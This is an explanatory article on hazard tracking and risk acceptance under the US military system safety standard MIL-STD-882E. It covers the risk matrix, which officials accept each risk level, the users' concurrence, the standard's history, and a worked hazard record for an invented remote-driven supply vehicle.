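# Tracking hazards to closure and accepting the remaining risk in US defense programs

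## The people, the risk levels and the steps of the procedure

System safety is the branch of engineering that looks for ways a machine could kill or injure people, destroy property or harm the environment, and then removes or reduces those dangers. US defense programs practice it under a military standard, MIL-STD-882E, which the Defense Department issued in May 2012 and amended in September 2023. A program that follows the standard uses a hazard tracking system to log every hazard it finds, estimates the risk and tries to lower it. If the hazard is still there, a government official must formally accept the remaining risk before anyone uses or tests the equipment, and higher risks require more senior officials.

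The aim is acceptable risk, which can be far from zero risk. The Department of Defense's *Standard Practice System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012) defines acceptable risk as risk that the appropriate authority "is willing to accept without additional mitigation". The definition sets no numerical threshold, so acceptance depends a good deal on who that authority is and what the engineers have told them.

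### Hazard, mishap and risk

A hazard is a real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap. A mishap is an unplanned event, or a series of them, that causes death, injury, occupational illness, or damage to property or the environment. The standard also counts environmental harm from planned events as a mishap, though this matters little for aircraft crashes. If a design routes a fuel line too close to a hot duct, the routing is a hazard from the day the drawing is finished, even if it never causes a fire, which would be the mishap.

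Severity is the size of the harm that the mishap could do, probability is the likelihood that it will occur, and risk combines the two. All five words are in the standard's list of mandatory definitions.

"Residual risk" is not in that list, although safety engineers routinely use the phrase for the risk that remains after the chosen mitigations are in place. The previous edition, the Department of Defense's *Standard Practice for System Safety* (2000), or MIL-STD-882D, included the term "residual mishap risk". In *MIL-STD-882E*, a conference talk on the new definitions, Rodriguez (2012) gave two reasons for dropping it. The old term implied that risk was accepted only once, after the program had finished or exhausted its mitigations, while department policy since 2007 had required acceptance before any exposure. It also encouraged programs to "close" hazards and stop looking for ways to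 reduce them further.

Three terms took its place:

- Initial risk is the first assessment of a hazard, which stays fixed as a baseline.
- Target risk is the level that the program manager plans to reach.
- Event risk is the risk of one particular configuration of hardware and software during one particular event, such as a flight test or the system's entry into service.

The closest current equivalent of residual risk is probably the event risk of a system with all its planned fixes installed. Rodriguez's second reason also affects what "closure" can mean. Only elimination removes a hazard permanently, so the program office still has to monitor a hazard after its risk has been accepted.

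### How a code becomes a risk level

Engineers rate each hazard's severity from 1 to 4 and its probability from A to E, or F if the hazard no longer exists. The table shows the standard's two scales and the risk level its matrix assigns to each pair of ratings. The probability descriptions use the standard's wording for a single item, such as one aircraft.

| Probability | 1 Catastrophic: death, permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental harm, or a loss of $10 million or more | 2 Critical: permanent partial disability, at least three people in hospital, reversible significant environmental harm, or a loss of $1 million to under $10 million | 3 Marginal: lost work days, reversible moderate environmental harm, or a loss of $100,000 to under $1 million | 4 Negligible: injury without a lost work day, minimal environmental harm, or a loss under $100,000 |
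|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Frequent: likely to happen often | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| B Probable: will happen several times | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| C Occasional: likely to happen at some time | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| D Remote: unlikely but possible | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| E Improbable: so unlikely that one can assume it will not happen | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
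| F Eliminated: cannot happen | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated |

The number and the letter together form the risk assessment code. For example, a hazard that could kill a pilot and is unlikely, but possible, during the life of one aircraft has a severity of 1 and a probability of D. Its code is 1D, and the cell where column 1 meets row D gives its risk level, which is Serious. If new data raised the probability to C, the code would become 1C and the level High, while lowering it to E would make the code 1E and the level Medium.

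Severity is usually easier to assign than probability. A hazard is Catastrophic (category 1) if it could kill one person, or if it could destroy a $10 million aircraft without hurting anyone. A hazard that could kill one mechanic therefore gets the same severity number as one that could bring down a transport full of troops. A Catastrophic hazard carries at least a Medium risk, however rare the mishap, unless the program eliminates the hazard. Training, warnings and protective equipment can never justify probability level F, which is reserved for eliminated hazards.

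Probability leaves more room for judgment. The standard's main text describes the levels in words, though real frequency data is preferred where a program has any. The only figure it gives is for Improbable, which generally means less than one in a million, with no unit such as flight hours. Programs must record any numerical definitions they use. The scale also has separate wording for a whole fleet. For example, a Remote mishap is unlikely in the life of one aircraft but "can reasonably be expected to occur" across a fleet.

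Programs may tailor the scales and the matrix if their military department formally approves. The U.S. Air Force (2014) allowed its program offices to add numbers to the probability levels if the numbers agreed with the standard's wording, but barred them from changing the severity categories.

### Who accepts which risk

The officials who accept risks belong to the acquisition chain, the line of managers who develop and buy weapons. The program manager is a government official, not an employee of the manufacturer, and runs a single program, such as one aircraft type. A program executive officer oversees several program managers. The component acquisition executive heads acquisition for a military department or agency. In the Navy, this executive is an assistant secretary, whom its *OPNAVINST 5100.24B* (2007) named as the authority for High risks.

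MIL-STD-882E does not specify which of these officials accepts each level of risk. The 2012 text referred readers to a separate Department of Defense instruction. The amended scope, as given in GlobalSpec's catalog entry for the current edition, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), refers them to the department's 5000 series of instructions in general. The current rule is in the department's *Engineering of Defense Systems* (2020). Before a program exposes people, equipment or the environment to a known hazard, the program manager must accept a Medium or Low risk, an official at program executive officer level must accept a Serious one, and the component acquisition executive must accept a High one. For Serious and High risks, a user representative must formally concur first.

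The instruction also allows the defense acquisition executive, the department's top acquisition official, to accept High risks. When several services share a program, the accepting officials come from the lead service or agency. The program's lead systems engineer is responsible for documenting that each risk has been accepted.

Under this rule, the probability letter can determine who accepts a risk and whether the users must agree. A 1D hazard goes to program executive officer level and needs the users' formal agreement. If the engineers, who work for the program manager, rate the same hazard 1E, the program manager can accept it without that agreement, though the mishap would be just as deadly. Of the 20 possible codes in the matrix, nine are Serious or High and so require the users' agreement.

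The middle level of risk acceptance is changing. *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success* (Lopez, 2026) reports that Pete Hegseth, head of the department now called the War Department, announced in November 2025 that program executive offices would become offices of "portfolio acquisition executives". DefenseScoop quoted initial directives for officials to work out how program executive officers could take on the new role, possibly by merging offices with related products. The 2020 instruction assigns Serious risks to "program executive officer-level", which presumably now means the portfolio acquisition executive wherever one has taken over.

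### The users and their veto

The users are the people who will operate and maintain the system, such as pilots, crews and mechanics. They don't sign individually. A command or agency, called the user representative, speaks for them. Under the standard, the representative for a system entering service is the command formally designated through the joint requirements process. For tests, demonstrations and similar events, it is the command responsible for the people and equipment at risk. The first definition is out of date because it relies on the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, which the department has replaced, according to AFACPO, a website that follows acquisition policy.

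The user representative must also be a peer of the official who accepts the risk. *ESOH Risk Management for Fielded Systems* (Forbes, 2015), a set of Air Force slides on environment, safety and occupational health (ESOH), gives the example of one general officer representing the user when another accepts the risk. The rule is presumably meant to spare a colonel from having to refuse a general.

Forbes also explained that users must be able to block an acceptance they find intolerable, because they will live with the risk and the acquisition officials will not. Gill (2012), in *MIL-STD-882E*, a talk on acceptance under the new standard, described the users' concurrence as a recommendation, after which the authority can still decline to accept the risk. Accepting a Serious or High risk therefore requires the agreement of both the users and the authority.

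### The eight elements

The standard arranges the work in eight elements. Programs normally take them in this order but may go back and repeat some.

1. Document the system safety approach: the program manager and the contractor write down how they will manage hazards, who will accept risks, and how the hazard tracking system will work.
2. Identify and document hazards: engineers examine the hardware, software, interfaces and intended use, and enter each hazard in the tracking system, so this is where logging begins.
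3. Assess and document risk: they rate severity and probability and record the resulting code.
4. Identify and document risk mitigation measures: they list possible fixes and estimate how far each would lower the risk.
5. Reduce risk: the program weighs the cost, feasibility and effectiveness of those fixes, then picks some and carries them out.
6. Verify, validate and document risk reduction: engineers confirm by analysis, testing, demonstration or inspection that the fixes are in place and that they work.
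7. Accept risk and document: the official with authority over that risk level accepts the risk before exposure, and the program logs the decision.
8. Manage life-cycle risk: once the system is in service, the program office monitors it, keeps the log up to date and seeks a new acceptance if a new hazard appears or a known risk turns out to be higher.

Element 4 ranks the ways to deal with a hazard. The best is a design that removes the hazard, followed by design changes that reduce the risk, engineered safety features or devices, warning devices, and finally signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. For Catastrophic and Critical hazards, programs should avoid relying on that last group alone. Those measures are also the quick ones, and Gill recommended them as an immediate step when a fleet has to keep operating until a proper repair is available.

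Risk acceptance, element 7, can happen many times for one hazard, even though the numbering suggests a single step near the end, because each acceptance is valid only for a given configuration, environment and way of operating. A program may need one acceptance for a flight test and another for entry into service. Gill noted that when a system enters service, officials should accept the risk at its current level, which can be higher than the target if some fixes are missing or unverified. The tracking system records each acceptance, along with the hazard's description, risk ratings and mitigations.

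Much of this is older than 2012. In another talk from the same day, *MIL-STD-882E*, Gill (2012) compared the elements of the two editions and judged the fundamentals unchanged. The most telling difference is in the last two elements, where MIL-STD-882E replaced acceptance of "residual mishap risk" with "accept risk", and the tracking of hazards and residual risk with "manage life-cycle risk".

### System risk and operational risk

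Everything so far concerns system risk, which comes from the machine itself, such as a gearbox that can break in flight. Operational risk comes from the mission, such as flying a sound helicopter through a valley at night in bad weather. Acquisition officials accept system risk, while military commanders accept operational risk and, as Forbes pointed out, don't need input from the acquisition side to do so.

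The division is easy to apply while a system is in development, but harder once hundreds of aircraft are flying and engineers discover a new High risk. Read literally, the rule then requires either that the risk be accepted immediately or that all flying stop, which Forbes called an "impossible situation". The Air Force added a workaround to its policy in September 2015. The program manager had 24 hours to notify the component acquisition executive and the commander who represented the users. The notice started an interim acceptance, typically of several days, unless one of those two objected. In that time the program manager was to warn the units in the field, look for short-term precautions and prepare a fuller request.

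Under the same policy, only the commanders of the operational commands could ground aircraft, each for the aircraft under their own command. The program manager and the component acquisition executive could recommend grounding, and the user representative could withhold concurrence. If the acquisition executive and the user representative failed to agree on accepting a High risk, each commander had to either ground the aircraft or accept the risk and keep flying.

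Gill had described the overlap a little differently three years earlier. In her account, commanders deciding on a fielded system give or refuse the users' concurrence, while formal acceptance stays with the acquisition chain. The two accounts are hard to reconcile when acquisition officials refuse to accept a risk. Under the Air Force's version, the commander who needed the aircraft could authorize a fleet to keep flying with a High risk that no acquisition official had accepted.

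## One hazard record followed from first entry to reopening

The hazard tracking system keeps a separate record for each hazard, which officials rely on when deciding whether to accept a risk. The U.S. Air Force called the system the core of the MIL-STD-882E process.

### What a record contains

Section 4 of MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), is mandatory for any contract that invokes the standard. It sets the minimum contents of a tracking system:

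- the hazard
- the mishaps that could follow from it
- the initial, target and event risks
- the mitigation measures that engineers have identified
- the measures that the program has selected
- the status of the hazard
- the verification that the measures reduced the risk
- each acceptance of the risk

A program can record more about each hazard by adding Task 106, a set of requirements that applies only if the contract names it. In *MIL-STD-882E*, a conference talk on tracking systems, Thacker (2012) counted ten additions: the system, the subsystem, the versions of hardware or software that the record covers, the relevant requirements, the system's mode (such as maintenance or transport), the causal factor, the effects, the people responsible for action, any data on hazardous materials that the government asks for, and a hazard management log. The log contains the original entry and every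 later change to the record.

The log is probably the most important addition. The standard's definitions make the initial risk a fixed baseline, and Section 4 requires programs to document each acceptance, but neither requires a history of other changes. Without a log, an engineer could replace an assessment of 1D with 1E before anyone had accepted it, and a later reader could not tell. Task 106 also requires each acceptance entry to give the title and organization of the official who accepted the risk and of any user authority who concurred, the date, and the location of the signed document.

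Thacker's sample database went further than Task 106 by including a field for the current risk, separate from the initial, target and event risks, and an estimated completion date for each fix. He also recommended describing a hazard by its source, mechanism and outcome. In one of his examples, the source is a sharp edge, the mechanism is contact with unprotected skin, and the outcome is a cut.

### Access, data rights and the closed loop

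Under Task 106 the contractor builds and maintains the tracking system. The standard gives both the contractor and the government access to it, and gives the government "government purpose rights" to everything in it and to the studies, analyses, test data and notes behind the entries. These rights let the government use the data itself and share them with other companies that work for it, but not for commercial purposes. Thacker advised programs to settle access and rights at the start. A vehicle can outlast its design contract, and the next contractor will need to know why the first one rated a hazard 1E.

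The government can also require regular deliveries of the data. Another optional task, for a hazard management plan, calls for them during the contract and when it ends. GlobalSpec's catalog of standards lists a standard data format for such deliveries. The contractor also needs to know when the government accepts a risk, but the standard is looser about this. Task 106 lists notification procedures among the details a contract may specify, but doesn't require them.

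The standard calls the tracking system "closed-loop" without defining the phrase. In practice, it means that whatever happens to a hazard has to be entered in its record, including verification results and each acceptance of its risk. After the defense system enters service, the program office updates the record as the users, missions, hardware, software and mishap data change. The office needs procedures that alert its safety staff to these changes, for example by including them in the process that controls design changes. After a serious mishap, the office also gives investigators an analysis of the hazards that contributed to it.

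The 2023 amendment appears to have changed none of this. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) lists the amendment's changes, which mostly concern harm to civilians and do not affect hazard tracking. Hales also describes the department's search for a non-government standard to replace MIL-STD-882E, since federal agencies are required by law to use such standards where practical. A working group started with 31 candidates and found only one worth a full evaluation, a standard from the engineering society SAE International. The group rejected it in December 2022, partly because its criteria for hazard tracking were insufficient.

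### The first entry

The vehicle, failure rates and documents in the following example record are invented, but the procedure comes from the standard.

An Army program is developing an uncrewed supply vehicle that an operator drives by radio. If the radio link drops, an emergency stop should halt the vehicle. Engineers expect each vehicle to lose its link 20 times over its life. The emergency stop fails silently once in 1,000 demands, and a person is in the vehicle's path 1 time in 10. The example uses only hardware because the standard treats software differently. A real program would also have a lot of software, and could use the Department of Defense's guide to safety precepts for uncrewed systems, which covers both hardware and software.

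Multiplying the three figures gives the expected number of fatal mishaps in the life of one vehicle: 20 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.002, or one death for every 500 vehicles. To turn this number into a letter, the engineers use the example bands in the standard's Appendix A, which is guidance and not a requirement:

- A, Frequent: 0.1 or more
- B, Probable: from 0.01 to just under 0.1
- C, Occasional: from 0.001 to just under 0.01
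- D, Remote: from 0.000001 to just under 0.001
- E, Improbable: under 0.000001

The table gives the arithmetic for the whole history of the record. Severity is always 1, because the mishap could kill someone.

| Stage | Expected fatal mishaps in one vehicle's life | Code and risk level | Who must accept the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| First entry | 20 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.002 | 1C, High | Nobody yet |
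| Tests inside an exclusion zone | 20 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.00002 | 1D, Serious | Program executive officer level, after the users concur |
| Service with a watchdog, assumed independent | 20 × 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.0001 = 0.0000002 | 1E, Medium | Program manager |
| Service after the fleet data | 20 × 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.0101 = about 0.00002 | 1D, Serious | Program executive officer level, after the users concur |

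The engineers describe the hazard using Thacker's three parts. The source is a heavy vehicle moving without a driver, the mechanism is a lost radio link followed by a failed emergency stop, and the outcome is a person's death. They record an initial risk of 1C, the program manager sets a target of 1E, and the status is "open".

They also list possible fixes and how much they expect each to reduce the risk. Putting a driver back on board and removing the radio would eliminate the hazard but defeat the vehicle's purpose. A watchdog, a second circuit that cuts power to the wheels if the emergency stop doesn't act, would be an engineered safety device. A siren would be a warning device, and an exclusion zone would be a procedure.

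The attached evidence consists of the calculation, radio trials, bench tests of the emergency stop, and an estimate of how often people stand in front of the vehicle. The estimate is the weakest evidence because it depends on how soldiers will behave around a machine they haven't used yet. If the engineers had guessed 1 time in 25 instead of 1 in 10, the calculated probability would have been 0.0008, which is Remote, and the initial risk would have been Serious instead of High.

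Nobody signs a risk acceptance at this stage, because the vehicle is still only a design. If the program wanted to run it among people in this configuration, the component acquisition executive would have to accept a High risk, and the user representative would have to concur first.

### An acceptance for one series of tests

The program builds a prototype before the watchdog is ready. To test the prototype, the program fences off part of a range and posts guards to keep people out, which reduces the chance of someone being in the vehicle's path to 1 in 1,000. The expected number of mishaps falls to 0.00002, and the risk assessment code becomes 1D.

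This is an event risk, and it needs its own acceptance before the first test. In her talk on risk acceptance, Gill advised programs to review the test plan and the configuration before each test, or before each series of tests that keeps the same configuration and environment. Tests can introduce their own hazards, and also protections that won't exist later, such as the exclusion zone. The zone is a procedure, so it shouldn't be the only protection against a hazard that could kill, but here it supplements the emergency stop and will last only as long as the tests.

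In the Army, a formal summary of the safety data supports the decision. According to *Safety Verification*, an archived web page about Army safety documents, the developer uses the summary to describe how hazardous the item could be, assess the risk and recommend procedures or other corrective actions. The Army's test command issues safety releases for test events. It also issues safety confirmations, which give the developer the testers' findings and state whether the item meets its safety requirements.

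For the supply vehicle, the program attaches the summary, the test plan, a map of the exclusion zone and a list of the prototype's parts. The command responsible for the test crew concurs as user representative, and an official at the program executive officer level accepts the risk. The program enters both titles, the date and the location of the signed document.

Their signatures cover this prototype, on this range, with this exclusion zone. Suppose the program later demonstrates the vehicle to visitors outside the fence. The chance of someone being in the way might return to 1 in 10, which would put the risk back at 1C. The existing acceptance wouldn't cover the demonstration, and the program would have to ask the component acquisition executive to accept the risk.

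The 1D rating also depends on how the program measures exposure. The calculation uses all 20 link losses from a vehicle's life, although the tests may last only a few weeks. If the engineers counted only the tests and expected half a link loss, the result would be 0.5 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.0000005. The probability would then be Improbable and the risk Medium, so the program manager could accept it without the users' formal agreement. The appendix allows either approach, because a program can measure exposure by the life of one item, miles driven, years of service or other units. The program must document its numerical definitions, so a reviewer can at least see which approach it chose.

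### Entry into service

Once the vehicle is in the field, soldiers will load and unload it, so the exclusion zone must be removed and the chance of a person being in the way returns to 1 in 10. The watchdog now provides the extra protection. It fails once in 10,000 demands, and the engineers assume that it fails independently of the emergency stop. A fatal mishap would then require both devices to fail on the same occasion, which lowers the expected number to 0.0000002 and the code to 1E.

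The program now has to show that the watchdog is in place and that it works. It attaches inspection reports showing that production vehicles carry the watchdog, along with the results of 30,000 bench trials with no failures. If the true failure rate were 1 in 10,000 or higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be about 5% at most, so the trials support the figure reasonably well.

The program manager accepts the Medium risk. The users take part in the discussion, as the standard requires throughout a system's life, but their formal concurrence isn't necessary. The risk has now reached its target, and the program changes the status from "open" to "closed".

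If some early vehicles lacked the watchdog, the same record would need a second event risk for them. Their risk would still be 1C, because a fix doesn't lower a vehicle's risk until mechanics have installed it. The field that ties a record to particular hardware versions exists for cases like this, and it is one of the fields that may be missing from records kept under a contract without Task 106.

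The weakest part of the file is its claim that the emergency stop and the watchdog fail independently. Engineers can multiply the two failure rates only if a failure of the emergency stop doesn't make a failure of the watchdog more likely, and none of the evidence tests that assumption. The two share a power supply on the vehicle, but the watchdog ran on the laboratory's supply in the bench trials.

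Under Task 401, the standard's optional safety verification task, contractors are to consider induced or simulated failures when they test equipment. A technician might have found the problem in an afternoon by disturbing the power supply of a complete vehicle.

### New evidence reopens the record

The fleet grows to 400 vehicles, and mechanics test the emergency stop on each of them 250 times a year. Over three years that makes 300,000 tests, and the stop fails in about 300 of them, as expected. In three of those failures, the watchdog has also failed. If the two devices failed independently, the expected number of double failures would be 0.03.

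Investigators trace all three to the shared power supply, where a drop in voltage had frozen both circuits. So roughly 1 emergency-stop failure in 100 also disables the watchdog. Including the watchdog's own rare failures, the chance that it won't act when the stop has failed is about 0.0101. The expected number of fatal mishaps is about 0.00002 per vehicle, a hundred times the earlier estimate, so the code returns to 1D. A better watchdog would hardly help, since even a perfect one would lose power along with the emergency stop.

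The program understandably missed this fault before. The emergency stop fails once in 1,000 demands on average, so a double failure occurs about once in 100,000. At 20 link losses per vehicle, ordinary use would take about 5,000 vehicle lifetimes to produce that many demands. The fault was discovered only because the mechanics tested the stop so often and somebody compared their reports.

The program office changes the record's status back to "open", adds the shared power supply as a causal factor and enters the new event risk of 1D. The log keeps the old rating beside the new one. The office also attaches the mechanics' reports, the examinations of the three vehicles and a wiring diagram. The program manager had previously accepted the risk as Medium. Because it has risen to Serious, an official at program executive officer level must accept it, and the users' command must concur, before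 anyone continues using the vehicles.

Forces that depend on a fleet generally won't accept grounding it, so Gill suggested accepting the higher risk for a specified period, long enough to fund and install a fix. In this case, the official accepts the 1D risk for 12 months while contractors give the watchdog its own power supply.

Until then, crews receive orders to stay clear of a moving vehicle, which might reduce the chance that someone is in its path from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100. The expected number of mishaps then falls tenfold, to about 0.000002, but the code is still 1D. The Remote band spans a factor of 1,000, so a program can make a vehicle much safer, or much more dangerous, without changing the letter or who signs.

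To return the risk to 1E, the program must also show that, with the new power supply, fewer than about 1 in 2,500 emergency-stop failures would disable the watchdog as well. Showing this from fleet data with 95% confidence would take about 7,500 emergency-stop failures without a double failure, or 75 years of the mechanics' tests. The program therefore has to rely on an analysis of the wiring and on tests with deliberately induced power faults. If these are convincing, the program manager can accept a new event risk of 1E for the vehicles with the modification. Vehicles still waiting for it remain at 1D.

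The fault had been in every production vehicle from the beginning. For three years, soldiers worked beside a machine with a Serious risk that no official at the right level had accepted and that their own command had never formally agreed to. Nobody had broken the rule, because officials accept risks based on what the program knows at the time, and the program manager had signed for the risk that the evidence appeared to support.

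### What "closed" can mean

The standard requires a status for every hazard but doesn't list the permitted labels or define "closed." Its closest term is probability level F, Eliminated. Programs therefore choose their own terms, as the V-22 Osprey program did. One program may close a record only when the hazard is gone, while another may close it as soon as an official has accepted the risk. The two records can look identical in a summary, even though the mishap can still happen in the second case.

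When a program closes a hazard by eliminating it, the hazard stays eliminated only while the design stays the same. If the Army had put a driver on board and removed the radio, the hazard of a lost link would have disappeared. But the driver could then have died in a rollover, and that hazard would have needed its own record. If a later version brought back remote driving, the lost-link hazard would return but still be marked eliminated unless somebody remembered to check the record.

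The label for closure by acceptance leaves out more information, including how severe the mishap would be, which versions the acceptance covers, whether it expires, and which assumptions keep the probability low. For the supply vehicle, the most important assumption, that two circuits were independent, was false.

A record can also be open after an official has accepted the risk. The supply vehicle's record is open during the 12 months of repairs because work remains. Thacker's sample database avoids some of this confusion by recording the status, the current risk and the acceptances in separate fields. A manager who asked only for a list of open hazards would have missed the supply vehicle for the three years when its rating was a hundred times too low.

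## How the Defense Department settled who may accept a risk

The Defense Department imposed the two central requirements for accepting risk in a memo of March 7, 2007, five years before it issued MIL-STD-882E, the standard where engineers usually encounter them. Programs had to obtain formal acceptance of a risk before exposing anyone to it, and the users had to agree first if the risk was Serious or High. The 1993 edition of the standard had already recommended sending higher risks to more senior officials.

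### Suggested signatures in 1993 and 2000

The department issued its first system safety standard in 1969. *Overview of Draft MIL-STD-882D w/CHANGE 1* (Smith and Forbes, 2009), a conference talk on a planned revision, traced the emphasis on risk acceptance to the 1977 edition.

The Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1993), or MIL-STD-882C, used "residual risk" more narrowly than engineers do now, to mean the risk of significant hazards with "no known control measures, no plans to control or incomplete control measures". The contractor had to document each of these risks, explain why the hazard remained and notify the "managing activity", usually the government office that was buying the system. The general requirements did not name an official who then had to accept the risk.

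An appendix of guidance advised program managers that "generally the greater the risk, the higher the approval level needed", and included an example matrix that matched each combination of severity and probability with an official.

The next edition, MIL-STD-882D, appeared in February 2000. According to Smith and Forbes, the Defense Department was then reforming its military standards, and 882 could survive only if it specified what programs had to achieve but not how. For the first time, the standard's binding section required "the appropriate risk acceptance authority" to accept residual risk formally. That section did not name the authority but cited an example table in the appendix, and the foreword referred readers to Regulation 5000.2-R, part of the department's acquisition rules at the time.

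The table below compares the two examples, which differ in a way that still matters. It uses the current codes and the current title, component acquisition executive, for the official the 1993 edition called the service acquisition executive.

| Risk assessment codes | Official suggested in 1993 | Official suggested in 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1A, 1B, 1C, 2A, 2B | Component acquisition executive | Component acquisition executive |
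| 1D, 2C, 3A | Component acquisition executive | Program executive officer |
| 3B | Program executive officer | Program executive officer |
| 1E, 2D, 3C, 4A | Program executive officer | Program manager |
| 2E, 3D, 3E, 4B | Program manager | Program manager |
| 4C, 4D, 4E | Program manager | As directed |

Seven of the 20 codes moved down to a less senior official, and none moved up. Both versions were only suggestions, but MIL-STD-882E gives every code the same risk level as the 2000 example did, and today's rule assigns those levels to the same officials, with the program manager also accepting Low risks. Under the 1993 example, the supply vehicle's 1D test risk in the worked record would have gone to the component acquisition executive. Under the mistaken 1E rating, it would have gone to the program executive officer, one level above the program manager who signed for it.

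Changes to the severity scale can also change who may accept a risk. The suggested threshold for a Catastrophic loss of equipment rose from $1 million in 2000 to $10 million in 2012. On the 2000 scale, a Remote chance of losing a $5 million drone, with no danger to people, would be coded 1D, a Serious risk. On the 2012 scale it would be 2D, a Medium risk that the program manager can accept without the users' formal agreement. Smith and Forbes described the increase in the threshold as an update for current program costs.

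The 1993 matrix gave users no role. The 2000 edition required the accepting official to "include the system user in the mishap risk review", and its appendix called for consulting the users' organization at the corresponding level before accepting a risk. The appendix also recommended that the program manager document the agreement between the two sides. But the binding section did not require the users to agree, so an official could accept a risk over their objections.

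### The accidents behind the 2007 memo

MIL-STD-882D was not a success at first. Smith and Forbes said it had "atrophied", along with system safety itself. No acquisition policy required programs to use it, and neither the government nor industry produced the guidance that was supposed to replace the deleted instructions. Program offices didn't need permission to put the standard in a contract, but there was confusion about this. The department's acquisition instruction of May 2003 gave only "limited and confusing guidance" on managing safety risks.

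The push for a firmer rule came from a wider campaign to reduce accidents. On May 19, 2003, the Secretary of Defense issued a memo titled "Reducing Preventable Accidents". In September the department created the Defense Safety Oversight Council to direct the response, and the council set up ten task forces on subjects from aviation safety to deployments. The department's director of systems and software engineering chaired the task force for acquisition and technology programs, which began work in January 2004 with the department's specialists in environment, safety and occupational health (ESOH).

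The task force tried to make safety part of ordinary engineering and program reviews. Smith and Forbes listed the main steps:

- In September 2004, a memo from the department's acquisition office made MIL-STD-882D mandatory for managing safety risks. Program managers also had to report the status of those risks, and any decisions to accept them, at technical and program reviews.
- In April 2005, the Defense Acquisition University released a course on the standard. It was the first formal guidance on how to use MIL-STD-882D, five years after publication, and more than 2,000 people had taken it by October 2009.
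- In November 2006, a second memo required program managers to cover each High and Serious risk at every program review. It also involved program offices in mishap reports, where they had to recommend changes to equipment that would make a repeat less likely.
- In March 2007, a third memo set the conditions for accepting a risk.

The first two memos mostly gave senior officials more information. The third required them to make a decision and changed when they had to make it.

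Forbes (2014), in *ESOH Risk Assessment and Acceptance*, explained that programs had previously sought acceptance only for residual risk, the risk that remained after the selected fixes were in place. Acceptance therefore typically came just before or just after a system entered service. Until then, test crews and sometimes troops could use the equipment at a higher risk that no senior official had reviewed. By the time the request arrived, the design was finished, and senior managers had "few, if any, options available other than to accept" the risk.

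Forbes connected the change to two kinds of fatal mishap. In one, aircraft were in developmental testing without all the protections planned for the test. In the other, troops in combat were using tactical vehicles that were still being modified to reduce a High risk of rollover. Under the old practice, both programs could regard their fixes as unfinished, so they had no residual risk to submit.

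He gave no names, dates or numbers of deaths, so it is hard to judge how many of these mishaps an earlier decision would have prevented. The aircraft are the stronger example, since a program can postpone a test until the protections are ready. With the vehicles, an official might well have accepted the rollover risk because the troops had nothing better to drive. An earlier request could still have led to faster repairs or a lower speed limit in the meantime.

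The memo, "Defense Acquisition System Safety – ESOH Risk Acceptance", closed this gap by requiring programs to have a risk accepted before exposure to the hazard, even if a fix was unfinished. The supply vehicle program therefore had to obtain an acceptance for tests on the range even though the watchdog wasn't ready. The memo also required users' formal concurrence for High and Serious risks, so users could now refuse a risk instead of only being consulted, as in 2000.

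Some parts of the department had already settled the separate question of how senior the officials should be. The U.S. Navy's *Navy System Safety Program Policy* (2007), which names an assistant secretary as the authority for High risks, came out on February 6, a month before the memo.

### From the memo to the current instruction

On December 8, 2008, the department added the memo's requirements to its main acquisition instruction, DoDI 5000.02. Gill quoted the text in her talk on risk acceptance. Before "exposing people, equipment, or the environment" to a known hazard, the program manager had to document that the right official had accepted the risk. The instruction divided the risk levels among officials almost exactly as today's rule does. The user representative had to "provide formal concurrence prior to all Serious and High risk acceptance decisions".

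The standard then had to be revised to match the 2008 instruction. Smith and Forbes presented the draft revision in October 2009 and listed support for the instruction among its purposes. They planned to amend MIL-STD-882D and keep its name, because department policies already cited it. The draft made the standard's definitions mandatory, partly to help programs carry out the acceptance policy, and added or updated terms including "event risk", "target risk" and "user representative". The department instead issued a new edition, MIL-STD-882E, in May 2012.

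The new standard therefore wrote an existing policy into a document that programs could put in their contracts. Its text on acceptance, reproduced in AcqNotes' *Element 7 Accept Risk and Document*, cites Instruction 5000.02 and repeats the requirement that users concur. It also requires that the government receive the system configuration and the documents behind each acceptance, and keep them for the life of the system. A contractor who read only the standard would learn that users must agree to a Serious risk, but would need the instruction to find out who accepts it.

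From November 2013, the standard and the instruction depended on each other. An interim version of the instruction, which Forbes quoted in his 2014 talk, adopted the standard's definition of the user representative. The standard defined the risk levels and the user representative, and the instruction named the officials who accept the risk. The January 2015 version of the instruction kept this arrangement.

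In November 2020 the department moved the rule again, this time to DoDI 5000.88, an instruction on the engineering of defense systems that replaced the part of the older instruction containing the rule. The levels of acceptance stayed the same, apart from the option of sending a High risk to the department's top acquisition official. The lead systems engineer now documents the acceptances instead of the program manager. The 2006 requirement to cover every High and Serious risk at program reviews stayed in force. The under secretary for research and engineering is responsible for the new instruction, whereas the old one came from the under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics.

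After the move, MIL-STD-882E still referred to Instruction 5000.02, which no longer contained the list of officials. Change 1, the amendment of September 2023, presumably fixed this by referring more generally to the 5000 series. The standard itself had never contained a binding list of officials, so there was none to revise.

### Who represents the users in each service

MIL-STD-882E defines the user representative by role and lets the services choose the command. The Air Force's 2015 policy is the most specific. As Forbes described it, the representative for a High risk on a fielded system is the commander of the lead command, the major command that represents all the others using that aircraft. Only that command can give or refuse the formal concurrence.

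The Air Force also changed what happens when the user representative and the component acquisition executive do not agree to accept a High risk. In October 2014, Forbes said that the service would have to ground the system in that case. Less than a year later, the published policy left the decision to the commanders who needed the aircraft, and each could choose to ground them or fly with the risk.

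Army and Navy programs start from the standard's general definition, under which the post can differ between programs, and between a test and entry into service in the same program. An older U.S. Army regulation, AR 385-16, gave users' organizations a weaker role. Officials who accepted risks for major programs gave formal feedback to the "combat developer", the organization that set requirements on behalf of soldiers, but only after accepting the risks. In 2023 the Navy went further than the department requires by extending user concurrence to some Medium risks.

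When several services share a program, the lead service accepts the risk. Gill and Forbes both said that each participating service should provide its own user representative, and that all the representatives must concur before the risk is accepted.

### The case for the users' agreement, and its limits

The main argument for concurrence, which Forbes gave, is that the users, not the acquisition officials, live with the risk. Consultation can't protect the users if the official who wants to proceed can ignore what they say.

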